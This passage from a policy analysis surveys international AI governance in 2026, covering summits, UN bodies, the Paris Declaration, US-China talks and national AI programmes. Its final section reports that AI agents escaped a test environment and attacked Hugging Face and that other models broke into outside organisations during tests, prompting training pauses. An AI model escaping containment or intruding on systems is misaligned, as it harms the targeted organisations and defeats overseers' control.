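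| Incident channel, September 2026 | Handle AI-related incidents | United States and China | None |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Common evaluation and incident reporting | 9 countries and 9 companies | None |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Keep humans involved in major military decisions | United States and China, by the American account | On military use only |

### Safety summits and the UN

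In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea brought together about 2,000 delegates to discuss military AI, and the governments there agreed on a call for its responsible development and use, according to the Dutch government (2023). That November Britain held the first global AI Safety Summit, where leading governments and companies backed a plan for states to help test frontier models before and after release. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* describes a British testing hub as part of the plan. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, 27 governments and the European Union promised to work out together which risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*.

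These were steps towards oversight, but neither summit gave an international body the power to enter a laboratory or stop a training run. American support weakened after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. At a summit in Paris the following month, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

The UN has contributed a scientific panel and a forum for talks, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to assess existing research and report every year. Its 40 members began three-year terms in February 2026. The United States forced a recorded vote on the appointments and lost it by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the American delegate called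 the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach". The panel can't inspect anything, so the objection was to the UN having any role.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that 170 countries sent representatives and that the second meeting will be in New York in 2027. One of the two chairs, the Estonian diplomat Rein Tammsaar, called the risks very real but said that governments should not "stop the innovation".

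Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI themselves) first, while most other groups put safety first. The consultation was not a decision, but it suggests that most governments would want a joint body to help them develop and use AI, which an inspectorate would not do. A sponsor that wanted many governments to accept limits would probably have to offer models, computing power or training in return.

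### China's organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, according to Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai, that is to promote cooperation and help make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The founders include 10 African and 12 Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026).

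It is still unclear what kind of joint body this is. Its announced aims are too general for an oversight body and include no shared laboratory. It might become a supply consortium if China used it to provide members with models or computing power. That would fit Chinese policy, which ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes as seeking wide adoption of cheap, open-source models abroad.

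Such a consortium could in theory restrain its members, since a country with access to good Chinese models has less reason to pay for its own. But anyone can already download many of those models without joining an organisation. If Laos or Pakistan never trains a frontier model, the main reason will be cost. China, the member with a large frontier programme, has announced no limit on it as part of the agreement.

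Kazakhstan signed the Shanghai agreement in July, and two months later it signed a European-led call for a different international institution. At least one government therefore saw no need to choose between the two.

### The call to control frontier AI

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page appeal (full text in President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

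Published counts of the signatories differ. The first list has 22 names, but two are Finland's president and prime minister and a third is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman* counted 22 states. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission the next day, probably by counting Finland twice. The appeal stayed open to more leaders, but there is no sign that the list grew in its first weeks. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) still gave the total as 20 countries and the EU.

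The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the appeal. The signatories therefore had few frontier programmes to restrain, and did not propose to restrain those they had. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding and specifies no thresholds. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a typical reason for signing. He said that his country wants to use AI effectively, and that safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders.

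Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison leaves out the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since IAEA inspectors mostly check promises that governments made in it. No government has made a similar promise about AI. An AI agency could begin by checking how companies test their models. That might be worthwhile, but it would not limit any state's programme. Argentina and Brazil's experience suggests that it helps if states restrain themselves before setting up an inspectorate to prove it.

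According to DCNews, Stubb also preferred a body like the IAEA, inside the UN, but told Politico he wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN. Støre hoped the G7 would take it up, as would Britain during its coming presidency of the G20. Leaving the form open, as with other vague offers, makes the proposal easier to support but gives a doubtful government little to weigh against its own programme.

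Trump rejected the idea the next day in his speech to the General Assembly. He dismissed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and promised to "encourage it, not rein it in", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the Security Council on 23 September, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, urged governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to limit cooperation to sharing good practice. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency responses and cooperation across borders, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Neither the United States nor China had signed the appeal.

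### The Paris Declaration

Britain, France and Japan did sign a later text, the Paris Declaration of 9 November. The other governments that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, but Google, Meta and xAI did not.

Signatories of the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also promised to share information about serious incidents and to protect whistleblowers. The declaration creates no international body, though the signatories agreed to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help.

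Five of the nine governments had also signed the September appeal, so they may still have wanted a new institution and accepted a weaker text to bring in Britain, France, Japan and the companies. The declaration mentions the appeal among earlier preparatory work, but signing the declaration did not commit the British or French government to an inspectorate.

The companies' signatures may matter more for oversight than the governments'. The United States did not sign, but three large American developers and suppliers of AI did. They promised to disclose the known risks of their models and, where appropriate, to support independent evaluation. If they keep these promises, foreign governments will learn more about American systems than the US government has agreed to tell them. An oversight body could later use the same methods. But a company's promise is weaker than a state's, because the company's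 government can overrule it.

Two of the signatories plan to continue the work. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement on AI during his country's G20 presidency in 2027. Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic digital cooperation that year, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

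### The United States and China in September

The United States and China, which have the largest frontier AI programmes, have mostly dealt with each other directly. Their officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Expectations were low before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The American government was accusing Chinese companies of copying capabilities from American models, and the Chinese government was accusing the United States of seeking a monopoly. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that the two presidents could help simply by acknowledging that AI was dangerous to both countries.

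On 26 September the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. They also agreed to continue discussing AI, which Trump's officials call "super intelligence", in a regular dialogue. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, although analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from getting worse.

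An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But the channel gives neither government a reason to build less, and it may even make racing feel safer because both sides can expect to contain some accidents. Its main value for restraint is that officials who use it may learn whether the other side tells the truth, which they would need to know before agreeing to anything larger.

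### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. It was their third meeting of the year, after Beijing in May and Washington in September, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

The American account of the AI discussion comes mainly from the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He told CNBC the next day that both presidents had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

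The Chinese account is more general. Global Times (2026), citing the official news agency, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The foreign ministry also recorded Trump calling for cooperation on super intelligence. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the ministry described no specific safety mechanism.

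The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one contains a commitment on military operations. Even that commitment would limit how the two armies use AI, not what their countries build. It would also be very hard to check from outside, because the satellites that can count missile silos can't show whether an officer approved a strike or how long he had to consider it.

At the same summit, Trump repeated that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He has been willing to discuss particular dangers with China but has rejected any wider body that might set rules for American companies. His government treats these as separate questions, so its refusal of UN oversight does not prove that it would refuse a bilateral agreement.

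The US Commerce Department issued new chip restrictions on 16 November that took effect on the day the presidents met. They cover remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. China could still buy Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called a second-tier chip, if the seller had a licence.

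In the earlier inequality, the restrictions reduce the chance $p$ that a Chinese programme succeeds and raise its cost $c$. This makes going alone less attractive, which could make China more likely to accept an offer of a joint body. But Washington has not offered China a share in one. Nor has it said that the restrictions would end if China stopped training frontier models, so China has no reason to give up its programme to escape them. If Chinese AI development slows, it will be because of coercion rather than an offer of a joint body.

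The restrictions may also give China more reason to make its own chips. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build a domestic supply, although he thought they were probably many years behind. He had an interest in defending the policy, which may have biased his estimate. The behaviour he described resembles Europe's response to American conditions on satellite launches.

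Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, at the G20 summit.

### What company leaders proposed

Some of the more specific proposals have come from people who run or work for AI companies. In July 2026 employees of several rival companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for the world to "pace" AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately, Fortune (2026) reported. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand them.

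In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. He wrote that slowing development worldwide would need China's cooperation, but also that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on chips. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Amodei's position is coherent, since a leader with a larger margin can slow down with less risk of being overtaken. To a Chinese official, though, it looks like an offer to cooperate on terms that would keep China behind, much as the Baruch Plan looked to Soviet officials.

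Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke to the Security Council on 23 September. Altman asked for common standards to measure capabilities and risks, and for fast, accurate reporting of incidents. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let states assess frontier models. These are proposals for oversight. A ban on biological weapons work might succeed because most governments would give up nothing they admit to wanting, but for the same reason it would not shrink a national AI programme.

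In October Altman described three possible paths for frontier AI: an international inspection agency, a merged laboratory that would supply partner countries, and a single dominant developer. The merged laboratory comes closest to the joint development bodies that researchers have designed, and it would also be a supply consortium.

How much Altman's merged laboratory could restrain partner countries would depend more on its terms than on the merger itself. If the partners only received models, they would be customers, as North Korea was under KEDO, and could lose their supply in a dispute. If they had votes and held copies of the models, they would have more reason to stop their own work. Altman also cannot make the offer alone. American companies would need permission to merge, and the US government would decide which countries could receive the most capable models. For now, the laboratory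 is an idea that a government might adopt, and there is no offer for states to accept.

The prospect of one dominant developer could push other countries to support either of the alternatives, because it makes failing to agree worse for them. But it could also persuade them to invest in their own models while they still can.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested something closer to the bridge-power partnership. In a speech in London that autumn, he called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build AI as well as govern it. He did not present this joint effort as a replacement for Canada's own.

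### National programmes since the offers

No government is known to have cancelled, delayed or shrunk a national AI programme because of these offers. Several governments have published their budgets and reasons, so the four tests can be applied to some programmes in more detail.

Canada's 2024 budget provided C$2 billion over five years to give Canadian researchers and companies better access to AI computing power. In the same year India's cabinet approved an AI mission costing about 104 billion rupees, then roughly $1.25 billion, over five years. Its aims included a public pool of at least 10,000 AI chips and AI models developed in India. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared the project with CERN, the joint European physics laboratory, and wanted companies of every size to be able to train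 very large models.

All three programmes existed before the offers of 2026, so they pass the first test, but they fail the second. Canada signed both the September appeal and the Paris Declaration, and its minister was calling for more building at about the same time. India signed neither. The European programme is partly a joint body, but its purpose is to add computing power in Europe. It might replace some national spending inside the EU, although the Commission presented it as a way to catch up with other countries, not to reduce the number of programmes.

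France is the clearest example of a government that supports oversight and still competes. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly in September that every region should develop its own computing power and large language models. He acknowledged a race to build frontier AI and said France intended to take part. Seven weeks later, France signed the Paris Declaration. Macron wanted the capacity to audit foreign models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". He sees a domestic AI industry and international oversight as serving the same goal, so an offer of oversight gives him no reason to give up the industry.

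The third test needs records of cabinet decisions, and most of these are still closed. Public statements are a poor substitute, but they all give reasons for continuing: access to computing power, economic growth and less dependence on foreign companies. The American government gives similar reasons, and Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The fourth test does not apply because no programme stopped, so none could be revived.

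This result is little evidence about whether a better offer could work. None of the international texts of 2026 offered a government a substitute for its own models or asked it to stop training them. Bargaining theory would predict no restraint here, even from a state that would accept a generous and credible share in a joint laboratory. But the record is evidence against the more modest hope that talks and common standards will slow national programmes by themselves.

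### The June suspension

A joint laboratory that supplied its partners with AI would have to convince them that the supply would last. In June 2026 an order from the American government led to an 18-day suspension of Anthropic's models, and any foreign government that relied on them had no vote on the order.

Such a suspension can matter even if it is short, because it changes the offer's credibility, $q$. In the earlier example, the state accepted at a credibility of 0.8, and the break-even point was 0.7. If a suspension lowers the state's estimate of $q$ to 0.65, the state refuses and builds its own, even though the sponsor has not changed the offer.

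The 18 days without the models were mild compared with the twelve years for which Britain lost access to American atomic research after the McMahon Act. A hospital or ministry that had built its systems around the models could not have known how long it would have to wait for them, although a foreign official could find their quick return reassuring.

Other governments have become more worried about dependence. In November, Nordic and Baltic ministers adopted a statement on relying too heavily on a few providers for critical digital services, and Macron's complaint about private actors is similar. But both concerns are broader than one American order and cover cloud computing and data as well as frontier models. The Canadian, Indian and European programmes all began before June 2026, so the suspension cannot have caused them, though it may have made them harder to cut. A budget paper that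 listed the suspension as a reason for new spending would be much better evidence of its effect than a general statement about sovereignty.

China, by contrast, had no dependable supply of American models to lose, because Anthropic and OpenAI already restricted access there. Years of export controls would also make Chinese officials skeptical of an offer to share models.

### Company pauses

Companies, rather than states, temporarily stopped some AI development in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta revealed that their models had also broken into other organisations during tests. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that summer.

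These pauses do not count as restraint by a state. The immediate cause was a failure of OpenAI's own controls, and no foreign government had offered the company or Washington anything in return for pausing. Trump opposed slowing down throughout. The incidents may have helped diplomacy indirectly, since the leaders who signed the September appeal cited AI systems that had bypassed safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission.

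The pauses also show that a developer can halt at least part of its training at short notice, which a future agreement between states might require. In Paris, OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies promised to build ways to shut down models they control, including during training. The signatories did not settle who could order a company to shut a model down.
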